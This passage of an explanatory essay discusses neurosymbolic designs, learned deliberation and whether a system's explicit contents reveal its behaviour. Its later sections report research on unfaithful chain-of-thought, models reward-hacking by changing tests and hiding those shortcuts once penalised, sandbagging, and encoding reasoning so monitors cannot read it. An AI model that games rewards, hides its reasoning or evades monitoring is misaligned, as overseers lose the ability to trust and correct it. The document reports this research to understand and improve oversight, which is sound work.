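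| Design | What it would mean if this design did as well as any other |
|---|---|
| A network that revises vectors | Exact search at this scale doesn't need explicit symbols |
| A language model reasoning in text | Written symbols are enough without a separate program |
| A language model with a checker | Symbols matter for checking, but a network can do the search |
| A language model with a solver | The search itself benefits from a symbolic program |

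The problems should grow well beyond the sizes used in training, because the design that does best with 20 items may not do best with 200. Some should have only one solution and some none, so that a lucky guess cannot replace a complete search. Half should be given as photographs, with a separate score for the facts each system extracts, to distinguish bad decoding from bad reasoning. If Kautz is right, the solver's lead will grow with the size of the problem. If the model with a checker did about as well as the solver on the largest problems, including those with no solution, his argument for symbolic search would be much weaker.

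## Can a network learn when to deliberate, and learn from a solver?

A solver helps a network only if the network calls it at the right moments and sends it the right problem. Nobody can list all these moments in advance, so the network has to learn both skills. Researchers have made progress on both, but in systems without an attention schema, and often with written reasoning instead of a solver.

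### When more thought is worth its cost

Deliberation pays when its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

(p_slow − p_fast) × V > C

Here p_fast is the chance of success when acting at once, p_slow is the chance after deliberating, V is the value of success, and C is the penalty for the extra time and computation.

Suppose the mouse gains 10 points for reaching the cheese and loses 1 point for searching. In a familiar maze, habit leads to the cheese 95% of the time and a search would raise this to 99%. The search would add 0.4 points on average, less than the 1 point lost, so the mouse should follow habit. If someone has moved a wall, habit may succeed only 40% of the time and a search 95%. The search would then add 5.5 points on average, so the mouse should search. Searching breaks even when it raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points.

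The mouse has to know what a search would add before it searches. De Neys found the same circularity in theories of human reasoning. The mouse needs an estimate that takes little computation, and possible triggers differ in how they produce one.

A fixed attention threshold doesn't estimate whether a search is worthwhile. If the mouse attends to the goal equally strongly in both mazes, the threshold starts a search in both or in neither. If starting the solver is a learned action, as in Kautz's 2022 article, the network can learn with enough practice that a strange wall usually makes a search worthwhile. A separate controller can use other signals, such as the fast process's confidence. Designers can adjust it without retraining everything else, but it will choose badly if those signals are wrong.

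### Separate controllers

*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* proposed an architecture called SOFAI, for "Slow and Fast AI", in which a metacognitive module monitors the system's reasoning. The module can choose a solver at every decision or once for a whole sequence of decisions. In a version for navigation, described in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), a fast solver always answers first, using past experience. It passes its answer and a confidence level to the module, which decides whether to call a slow solver. This avoids the circularity because the system's estimate comes from an answer it already has. But if the fast solver is confident and wrong, the module may never call the slow one to correct it.

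Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, applied SOFAI to planning. They report that it solved a wider range of problems than leading planners, with an acceptable trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) uses an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one.

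Sun questions the assumption that deliberation should start only after a quick answer falls short. He argues that explicit thinking in people can begin at the outset and continue throughout. Similarly, a mouse in an unfamiliar maze might do best to keep a search running while it walks.

Saha, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *System-1.x*, let the controller divide a single problem between fast and slow planning. They trained a language model, Mistral-7B, to play three roles. The controller splits a problem into parts and labels each one easy or hard. The fast planner writes the moves for an easy part directly, and the slow planner writes out a search before giving its moves. The slow planner learned by imitating A*, a standard search program that explores the most promising routes first. These are the results on 5 × 5 mazes:

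| Planner | Positions explored, on average | Valid plans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 3 | 48.7 |
| Slow only, stopped early | 13.6 | 37.2 |
| Each maze entirely fast or entirely slow | 13.6 | 50.0 |
| System-1.x, dividing each maze | 13.6 | 70.4 |
| Slow only | 24.4 | 94 |

Most of the benefit came from dividing the mazes. A controller that had to treat each maze as a whole did barely better than fast planning. In a block-stacking task that required longer plans than those in training, that controller sent almost every problem to the slow planner, so it saved little effort.

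Saha and colleagues also replaced the slow planner with A* itself. This version has an important part of Kautz's design, a trained network that chooses when to call an exact symbolic search. It explored 11.6 positions on average and produced valid plans 70.5% of the time, compared with 31.0% for A* alone under the same limit. The limit puts A* at a disadvantage, because a search that stops before reaching the goal returns no plan. They also counted positions, not computing time, and A* can finish a 5 × 5 maze long before a language model writes its first word. A controller like this would be more useful for problems where the search takes hours.

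### Networks that choose for themselves

In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used no controller. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 mazes, each paired with the record of an A* search and the shortest route. During training they randomly removed parts of the record, and sometimes all of it, so the network learned to answer with a full search, a partial one or none. The first token it writes determines whether it searches. Researchers can supply that token or let the network choose it.

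On 30 × 30 mazes, the network found a shortest route in 96.6% of cases when it chose whether to search, 97.6% when it had to search and 80.0% when it could not search. Letting it choose shortened the average search record from 854 tokens to 617. A maze counted as solved if any of 64 attempts found a shortest route, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

In larger and more crowded mazes, a greater share of the successful routes came from searching. The network may have switched to searching more often there, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that its quick attempts may have failed more often. The searching was also fragile. A version trained on mazes with walls on 30% to 50% of the squares solved none of the mazes with walls on 10% or 20%, even in slow mode, although fewer walls should make a maze easier. A* needs no training and works at any wall density.

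Since 2025, researchers have taught reasoning models a similar choice. These models usually write a long chain of thought for every question, often for no benefit. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, compared the two modes on competition mathematics, thinking improved a model's success rate on fewer than half of the problems at the four easier of five difficulty levels. They then trained models by giving each attempt this score:

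A = δ × s + R − R_ref

Here s is 1 if the model skips thinking and 0 if it thinks, R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and R_ref is the original model's average on that problem. The bonus for skipping, δ, corresponds to C/V in the mouse's decision. When δ is 0.05, thinking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model when to deliberate. A model that always thinks never discovers that it can skip thinking, so Zhang and colleagues made it skip in half of its training attempts. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a model that had already learned both modes soon stopped thinking altogether, even on hard questions. The paper's explanation is that a single token determines whether the model thinks, but the training did not reward that choice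 separately from the rest of the response.

Zhang and colleagues tried several values of δ on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The middle columns of this table cover 30 very hard problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the last covers three sets of problems:

| Version | AIME attempts without thinking (%) | AIME accuracy (%) | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
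| Original | 0 | 29.4 | – |
| δ = 0 | 0.2 | 34.8 | −33% |
| δ = 0.05 | 40.4 | 31.0 | −53% |
| δ = 0.1 | 83.5 | 26.7 | −65% |

With the largest bonus, the model skipped thinking too often and did worse than the original. With no bonus, it thought on nearly every AIME problem and still improved by more than five points. That gain must come from the additional training, so the model's higher accuracy is not good evidence that it chose well when to think.

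Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, found a much cheaper method. After some preliminary training in both modes, they used reinforcement learning to adjust only the token that determines whether the model thinks. This took about 2% of the computation that AdaptThink needs. But the results show how hard the choice is. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved 74.4% of the 2024 AIME problems when it always thought and 25.4% when it never did. After training, it thought on 56.4% of attempts and solved 52.9%. If it had chosen at random equally often, it would have solved about the same number:

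0.564 × 74.4% + 0.436 × 25.4% ≈ 53.0%

The model could not identify which of these problems needed deliberation unless training made one of the modes less accurate. It did better on an easier set, where it deliberated on 25% of attempts and solved 90.5%, compared with about 87% when the choice to deliberate was random.

Kim and colleagues also tested a fixed threshold, but for the model's confidence in answering directly rather than for attention. When they lowered it from 0.75 to 0.70, a smaller model answered 155 of 500 problems without thinking, up from 62, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.2%. Results could be just as sensitive to a threshold for attention.

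Other methods teach models how long to think. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model to begin each answer by choosing no reasoning, brief reasoning or extended reasoning. It scored 78.2% on competition mathematics, close to the original model's accuracy. Its brief answers were right more often than its long ones, which suggests that it used the long ones for harder problems. *When2Think* (2026) also trains a model to control the depth of its reasoning, and reports that this helps most on hard problems.

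An agent has to make the choice repeatedly, as the mouse does. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) treats every turn of a task as a separate choice between acting at once and reasoning first. The model in *AdaptR1* (2026), which answers questions that require several searches, learned to skip thinking at the first step and think later, when it had to combine what it had found.

### How often models think too much or too little

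In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models on easy questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod, and on hard puzzles and mathematics problems. Every thinking model wrote an average of at least 100 tokens of reasoning on the easy questions, and most wrote more than 1,300. For Qwen3-235B, a large model that can run with or without thinking, thinking used an average of 1,632 tokens on the easy questions and raised accuracy only from 96.9% to 98.3%. It raised accuracy on the hard problems from 18.9% to 55.5%.

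The contrast is partly built into the test. Aggarwal and colleagues kept only easy questions that a model without a thinking mode answered correctly eight times out of eight, and chose hard tasks on which a small thinking model had beaten a large model that did not think. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, used 235 tokens on the easy questions and got 65.0% of the hard ones right. Attempts to fix one fault often made the other worse, as happened when Zhang and colleagues raised δ.

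So a network can learn, at least roughly, when to deliberate. This favours treating deliberation as a learned action, as in Kautz's later article, over triggering it with an attention threshold, as in his slides. None of these systems used attention as a trigger, and in several of them difficulty or confidence gave some guidance. Attention might still be useful as one signal among others, since a mouse has no reason to plan a route to something it has barely noticed.

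### Learning through a solver

The network also has to learn what to send to the solver. Gradient descent doesn't help here, because a tiny change to the solver's input usually doesn't change its answer.

One remedy is to treat the solver as part of the outside world and use reinforcement learning, as developers do when they train language models to call tools. The network writes a problem, acts on the solver's answer and receives a reward, and training makes its choices more likely if the reward is higher than usual. This works with any solver, but the network gets only one reward for everything it sent, so a mouse that hits a wall may need many more runs to find out which of the 12 facts in its map was wrong.

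Kautz suggests training the network on the solver's inputs and outputs. The system stores each problem with the solver's answer. The network then guesses the answers to stored problems, and training adjusts its weights to bring its guesses closer to the solver's answers. Gradients pass only through the network, and a complete answer teaches it more than a reward does. However, this trains the network to do the solver's job and doesn't teach it to describe problems correctly. If the decoder misses a wall, the solver may return a route through it, and a network that learns to connect what the mouse saw with that route will learn the mistake.

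Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, found a way to get a useful gradient from an unmodified solver by calling it twice. The solver must minimise a total cost, such as the length of a route. The method works as follows:

1. The network estimates the costs w, and the solver returns the cheapest solution, y.
2. The training program calculates dL/dy, which measures how the error L would change if each part of y changed.
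3. It adjusts the costs to w′ = w + λ(dL/dy), where λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Parts that should not be in the solution now cost more, and missing parts cost less.
4. It calls the solver again with w′ to get a second solution, y′, and uses the difference between the two solutions as the gradient:

dL/dw ≈ −(y − y′)/λ

Suppose the mouse can reach the cheese through a puddle or by a detour with two stretches. The network estimates a cost of 5 for the puddle and costs of 2 and 4 for the detour, so w = (5, 2, 4). The solver returns the puddle, y = (1, 0, 0), but the correct answer is the detour, (0, 1, 1). If L counts the stretches where the two answers differ, dL/dy is (1, −1, −1).

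With λ = 1, the adjusted costs are (6, 1, 3). The detour now costs 4 and the puddle 6, so the second solution is y′ = (0, 1, 1), and the gradient is (−1, 1, 1). Training moves the original costs in the opposite direction. A step of 0.2 changes them to (5.2, 1.8, 3.8), and a second step changes them to (5.4, 1.6, 3.6). The detour then costs 5.2, less than the puddle's 5.4, so the solver chooses it. With λ = 0.1, the adjusted costs would have been (5.1, 1.9, 3.9). The solver would have chosen the puddle both times, and the gradient would have been zero.

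Vlastelica and colleagues tested the method on maps from the video game *Warcraft II*. A network estimated from a picture of the terrain how hard each square was to cross, and a standard shortest-path program used those estimates to find the route. The network learned from 10,000 maps marked with the best route but not with the true difficulty of each square. The combined system then found a best route on 96% of new 12 × 12 maps and 94% of new 30 × 30 maps. An ordinary image network, trained to predict the route without a solver, succeeded on 23% and 0%.

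In another test, the network took the flags of 40 countries as input and placed their capitals on a globe so that a solver could find the shortest tour. It learned only from correct tours. The system got 96.7% of new tours exactly right, and the positions it learned for ten capitals in Southeast Asia and Australia closely matched the real ones.

These results are encouraging for Kautz's proposal because a solver's answers taught a network to interpret pictures. A search of a trillion steps also becomes less of an obstacle to training, since the method compares two answers instead of tracing errors through every step. But it has to run the search twice for each training example, which would be slow for the problems that most need a solver. It also needs the correct solution, whereas a mouse usually learns only whether it got the cheese. Finally, the network only had to estimate costs on a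 grid that was already laid out, while a decoder for the attention schema would also have to work out which things exist and how they are related.

### Coming to need the solver less

Kautz predicts that a network that learns from its solver will come to need it less, much as practice makes people's skills automatic. SOFAI's designers also expect its fast solvers to handle more tasks as they gain experience.

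Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tested the idea on a language model, Llama-2-70B-chat, with slow prompting methods in place of a solver. The model answered each training question several times using a slow method, such as rephrasing the question first. Yu and colleagues kept only answers on which enough of the attempts agreed, discarded the intermediate steps, and trained the model to give the answers directly. The percentages of correct answers were:

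| Task | Quick answers before | Slow method | Quick answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Answering despite a misleading opinion | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| School mathematics | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

The model could do better than the slow method because training used only the more reliable answers. Practice at the task also helped. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own quick answers to the letter task, filtered in the same way, its score rose to 69.5%. Deliberation therefore accounts for only part of the improvement to 98%.

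The failure on mathematics matters more for Kautz, because these problems take several dependent steps. About 57% of the training answers were correct, so bad examples alone can't explain a score of 7%. Yu and colleagues mention another method that removes the written steps gradually, which does much better but still not as well as writing the steps out.

AdaptThink's results are compatible with this one, because its 7-billion-parameter model learned to skip long exploration but still wrote out steps. After training, the model skipped thinking on 99.6% of the problems in the same mathematics collection and got 91.0% right, up from 87.9% when it always thought. Its answers averaged 309 tokens, enough to include a worked solution, while the distilled model's averaged 18.

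Dualformer provides the closest evidence on learning from a symbolic solver. In fast mode, it found a shortest route in 80% of the largest mazes without writing out a search. A network of the same size trained only on finished routes did so in 30%. Dualformer thus learned something from records of A* searches that it could use without searching. But its fast-mode score fell from 91.8% on 15 × 15 mazes to 80.0% on 30 × 30 mazes, and a maze is an easy search problem. For the Pythagorean triples or a new airline roster, there may be no pattern that lets a network skip the search.

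The evidence supports a limited version of Kautz's prediction, in which networks can absorb deliberation when similar problems recur and the solution has a pattern they can learn. None of these experiments measured whether a network that could call a solver throughout training called it less often over time. A good test would measure this on familiar problems and on larger ones, and check that accuracy did not fall as the calls became rarer.

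Absorbing a skill also has drawbacks. When the mouse calls its solver, an engineer can read the map it sent and the route that came back, and check whether the decoder missed a wall. Once the network produces the route directly, those records no longer exist. Written steps may not reflect what produced an answer, but without them an engineer has to infer the reasons from the network's activations or its behaviour in other mazes. The mouse also loses the solver's guarantee that no shorter route exists on its map. It would be sensible to keep the solver and occasionally use it to check routes the mouse now takes from habit, especially after someone has moved a wall.

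## Do the explicit contents show what the system is doing?

An engineer who reads the goal and the map that a mouse sent to its solver knows exactly what problem the solver worked on, but she may still not know what the mouse is doing or why. The contents show her that only if she can read them, they leave out nothing important, and they cause the behaviour. Symbols make the contents easy to read but do not ensure the other two conditions. Nobody has tested whether a schema like Kautz's meets these conditions, so the evidence comes from written reasoning, networks with named concepts, and attempts to read a network's hidden states.

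### A goal on display and a cat nearby

Suppose the schema contains Go_To(Cheese), but the mouse takes nine steps to the cheese even though its map shows a five-step route. The mouse has smelled a cat near the short route. The smell got an attention weight of 0.08, below the threshold of 0.20, so the decoder didn't turn it into a symbol, but the network still used it to choose where to step. Everything in the schema is readable and true, but the engineer can't learn from it why the mouse took the longer route.

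A displayed goal can also have no influence on behavior. Suppose the cheese was nearly always on the left during training, and the mouse simply learned to turn left. The schema shows Go_To(Cheese) and the mouse gets the cheese, so the goal seems to guide the mouse. When the engineer moves the cheese to the right, the schema still shows the same goal, but the mouse turns left.

The formula for Neuro[Symbolic], y = f(x, g(z)), shows where both problems come from. The solver g receives only the problem z, so z fully records what determined the solver's answer. But the network f also receives another input, x, and can act on that instead of the solver's answer. And z covers only the rare occasions when the mouse deliberates.

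A schema can't include every influence on behaviour, because it has to be small enough for a solver to use. It would be enough to include every goal and anything else that would change the engineer's opinion of what the mouse is doing. An attention threshold does not ensure this, since something can matter a lot but get little attention.

An engineer can test whether the explicit contents cause the system's behaviour by changing only those contents. Testing whether they are complete requires holding them fixed while changing other things.

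In *Hector*, Paulander (2026) describes a chess program whose goals an engineer can watch. It plays endgames using a graph in which goal nodes send requests to subgoal and sensor nodes, which report back. When a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes a queen, activity moves from the part of the graph that promotes pawns to the part that delivers checkmate, and the program's next move serves the new goal. Paulander calls the program's ranking of goals a "lightweight attention schema", but a ranking that determines which goal gets control is closer to attention itself than to the model of attention that Graziano proposes.

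Hector won 97.0% of its king-and-pawn endgames against an opponent that moved at random. A standard reinforcement learning agent won 35.9%, but it did not get Hector's graded lessons, and each figure comes from a single run. Hector takes its moves from the most active part of the graph, so its goals should influence those moves by design. Paulander does not report looking for influences outside the named nodes, or forcing the pawn goal to stay active after promotion, which would directly test whether the goals have this influence.

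### Written reasoning and planted hints

Researchers have tested these claims most thoroughly on language models' chains of thought. This written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In the usual test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint.

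*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known study of this kind, by Chen and colleagues (2025). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the written reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The figure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

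Young also used a second method, which counted a case as faithful if the reasoning contained certain keywords, and otherwise asked three other models to judge it. The two methods often disagreed:

| Source of the hint | Faithful according to Claude (%) | Faithful according to keywords and other judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
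| The question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading program | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's row shows why reading the contents isn't enough to tell what the system is doing. The keyword method counted any mention of the professor's belief, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the same answer as if the opinion had played no part, so a reader would see the hint but not how it affected the answer.

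The percentages also depend heavily on the set-up. Young found DeepSeek-R1 faithful 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, and suggests that more explicit hints, a broader standard of faithfulness and updates to the model explain the difference. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) got 59% for the same model on a similar test, but only 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, so models that learn to reason in writing seem to reveal more.

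Some switches may not be due to the hint. One of Young's hints only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and the models switched answers 186 times. They switched 650 times with the hint about an earlier answer. If 186 of those switches were also accidental, there was no influence to report in more than a quarter of the cases.

Which text people read also matters. By a rough keyword count, acknowledgments of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. An engineer inspecting a schema should therefore read what the solver received rather than an explanation the network generates afterwards.

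Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might produce an argument that one river is longer than another, then produce an argument that it is shorter when the question is reversed in a separate conversation. Each argument may look reasonable, but they can't both reflect the information the model has about the rivers. Models trained to reason were more faithful on this test, but not entirely.

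A planted hint would also be a good test of a schema. The engineer could teach the mouse that cheese usually lies where there is a draught, then add a draught in the wrong place. If the mouse went there, she could check whether the schema had shown the draught or only Go_To(Cheese).

### Why researchers still read it

A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan to misbehave even when it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose authors include Bengio, recommends monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods. The paper concedes that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, but says this is true of every known method of oversight. Young cites a similar argument by Baker and colleagues that the text doesn't have to mirror the model's internal computation as long as it correlates with the behaviour people want to detect.

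There is some evidence that the explicit contents show what the system is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) cites work in which monitors that read models' reasoning were able to reliably catch them cheating on programming tasks. Results were mixed for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly.

Tests that use hints may also make written reasoning look less revealing than it is. A model can take an answer from a hint in one step without writing, whereas a complicated plan needs somewhere to store intermediate results. A model that has to write to carry out a plan should therefore find the plan harder to hide. But the same paper reports monitoring failures in four models even when they needed the written reasoning to reach the answer. For example, a model adding up 40 invoices may need to write down its running total to get the answer,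 yet never write that it left out one supplier on purpose.

Monitoring also depends on models not adapting what they write to whoever is reading. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at controlling their reasoning on request. OpenAI's November paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, was less reassuring. It found that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it out, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call their measures imperfect but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

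Others see the same trend. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. In December, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the unreleased models it tested.

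This trend gives a separate solver an advantage unrelated to exactness. A model may learn to reason without writing, but a solver cannot read the model's vectors, so the model has to write out any problem it sends to the solver. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program. Running the program produces the answer, so the program is certain to have determined it. The method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into a program. It also cannot show why the model chose that translation, as with the missing supplier.

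Training can make written reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for a given prompt is:

I = H(output | prompt) − H(output | prompt, reasoning)

H is again entropy. If a model is equally likely to fix a program properly or to cheat, its choice has 1 bit of entropy. If someone who reads the model's reasoning can predict the choice with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits of information about the choice.

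This training made monitoring easier in three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, and it needed no labelled examples of bad behaviour. But text can help predict what a model will do without explaining why. "I will now cheat" would earn a high score without giving a reason. Bakker and Anwar do find that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, though *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains would survive further training. Rewarding a schema in this way would encourage the network to display the goal that predicts its next moves, but the engineer would still need to check that the goal was causing them.

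### What happens when training punishes honesty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain why Google avoids penalising a model's written reasoning when that reasoning reveals shortcuts. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that a faulty program passes. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well.

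Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. The number it discussed in its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts overall.

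This was a small run, not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, discussion of the model's shortcuts was about as common at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Trainers could make the same mistake with a goal slot. Suppose the mouse keeps stealing cheese from a larder, and its trainers penalise it whenever Go_To(Larder) appears in the schema. The mouse could avoid the penalty by staying out of the larder, but also by going there from habit, without the symbol appearing. Trainers should therefore penalise the theft rather than the symbol. Even this may not be enough if the same weights produce both the behaviour and the schema's contents, because changing the behaviour can also change what the schema shows.

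### Extra information inside named concepts

A concept bottleneck model seems to solve the problem of completeness. One part of the network scores an input, such as a photograph of a bird, on human-named concepts like "red wings" or "curved beak". Another part must identify the species from those scores alone. In terms of the earlier formula, there is no x through which anything else could affect the answer.

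A concept's score can take many values, so a network might give "red wings" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another, even though their wings are equally red. The later part of the network can learn to use the difference, but a person would read both scores as "yes". Researchers call this leakage, because information about the answer gets through the concepts without being part of what they mean.

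In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a network to score images on two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They then used only these scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. None of those digits was a 4 or a 5, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", which doesn't help predict whether a digit is odd. The predictions were still better than guessing, so the scores must have carried some information about the digits' shapes.

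Rounding each score to yes or no would remove those traces, which is an argument for Kautz's discrete symbols over shortened vectors. The symbol Cheese is either in the schema or not, so there are no decimal places that could hold information about a cat.

But a set of symbols can still carry a hidden message. If the solver does not need ten of the symbols, the network can include or omit each one, which allows 1,024 combinations. If the network later reads the schema to decide where to walk, training might lead it to add Noise whenever it smells a cat, even in a silent maze. Written reasoning has the same weakness. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models learned to encode reasoning in text in ways a human monitor could not interpret.

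A substitution test can detect such messages. The engineer fills the schema with the correct symbols from an independent source, such as her own map of the maze, and leaves out anything irrelevant. If the mouse does just as well, the ordinary meaning of the symbols was enough. If it does worse, the network was probably relying on something else in its own version. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also describes, ran similar tests by paraphrasing models' reasoning, cutting it short and adding mistakes to it. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

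### Reading a plan that nobody asked for

The contents may not have to be explicit if researchers can read goals and plans directly from a network's hidden states. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible. The agent learned entirely from rewards, with no solver and no built-in model of the game.

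Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent represents a plan square by square. For each square, they asked in which direction the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. They trained linear probes to predict the answers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations for each possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest sum. Each probe was given only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, yet it did far better than probes given the board itself, so the agent had evidently worked out the information already.

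Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that would not work. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the plans in its activations became more accurate.

They then changed the plans. A probe has a vector w for each possible answer, and adding this vector to a square's activations g pushes the agent towards representing that answer:

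g′ = g + w

They built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction to the start of the long route, then checked whether the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route | Box's route, untrained probe |
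|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

A random disturbance also sent the agent the long way in up to a third of cases, but the trained vectors redirected it much more reliably. This is strong evidence that the agent was using the plan that the probes had decoded.

The evidence for completeness is weaker. Bush and colleagues had to choose the concepts in advance, and a probe can't detect a concept nobody thought to look for. The decoded plans often had small gaps, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. Sokoban also suits this method unusually well because the agent's activations have the same layout as the board.

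Language models can make plans that don't yet appear in their text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of the plan until the last word.

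Both experiments weaken the claim that people can inspect a network's goals only if it has a schema. A schema might still be more convenient, since its symbols would already have names and nobody would have to train probes for each network. But it should meet the standard Bush and colleagues set. If writing a different goal in the slot redirects the mouse less reliably than changing its hidden activations does, the hidden activations are the better place to look for its goal.

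### Can a network name its own concepts?

Anthropic's 2025 introspection experiments come close to testing whether a language model can already do the job of Kautz's decoder, which turns active concepts into symbols. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, placed concepts in models' activations and asked the models about them:

1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference served as a vector for bread.
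2. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.
3. While the model answered, Lindsey added the vector to its activations at one layer, much as McKenzie and colleagues did to distract Llama.
4. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected a thought, did so before using the word, and named the right concept.

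Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept about 20% of the time when the injection used the best layer and strength. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes does not explain its detections. It also could not have worked out the concept from its own earlier words, whereas Llama could have based most of its restarts on reading its own text.

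In the other 80% of trials, the model often reported nothing unusual, but the concept sometimes influenced its answer. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could make the model talk only about the concept, without reporting anything unusual.

A decoder that recognised each concept 20% of the time, independently, would be of little use, because it would produce all four symbols in the mouse's schema only about once in 625 attempts. But nobody had trained Claude for the task, and training can help a lot. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a model, after special training, detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. The paper objects that such training may install a new mechanism instead of revealing an ability to introspect. That is a fair point about introspection,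 but a decoder would be useful even if training had installed it.

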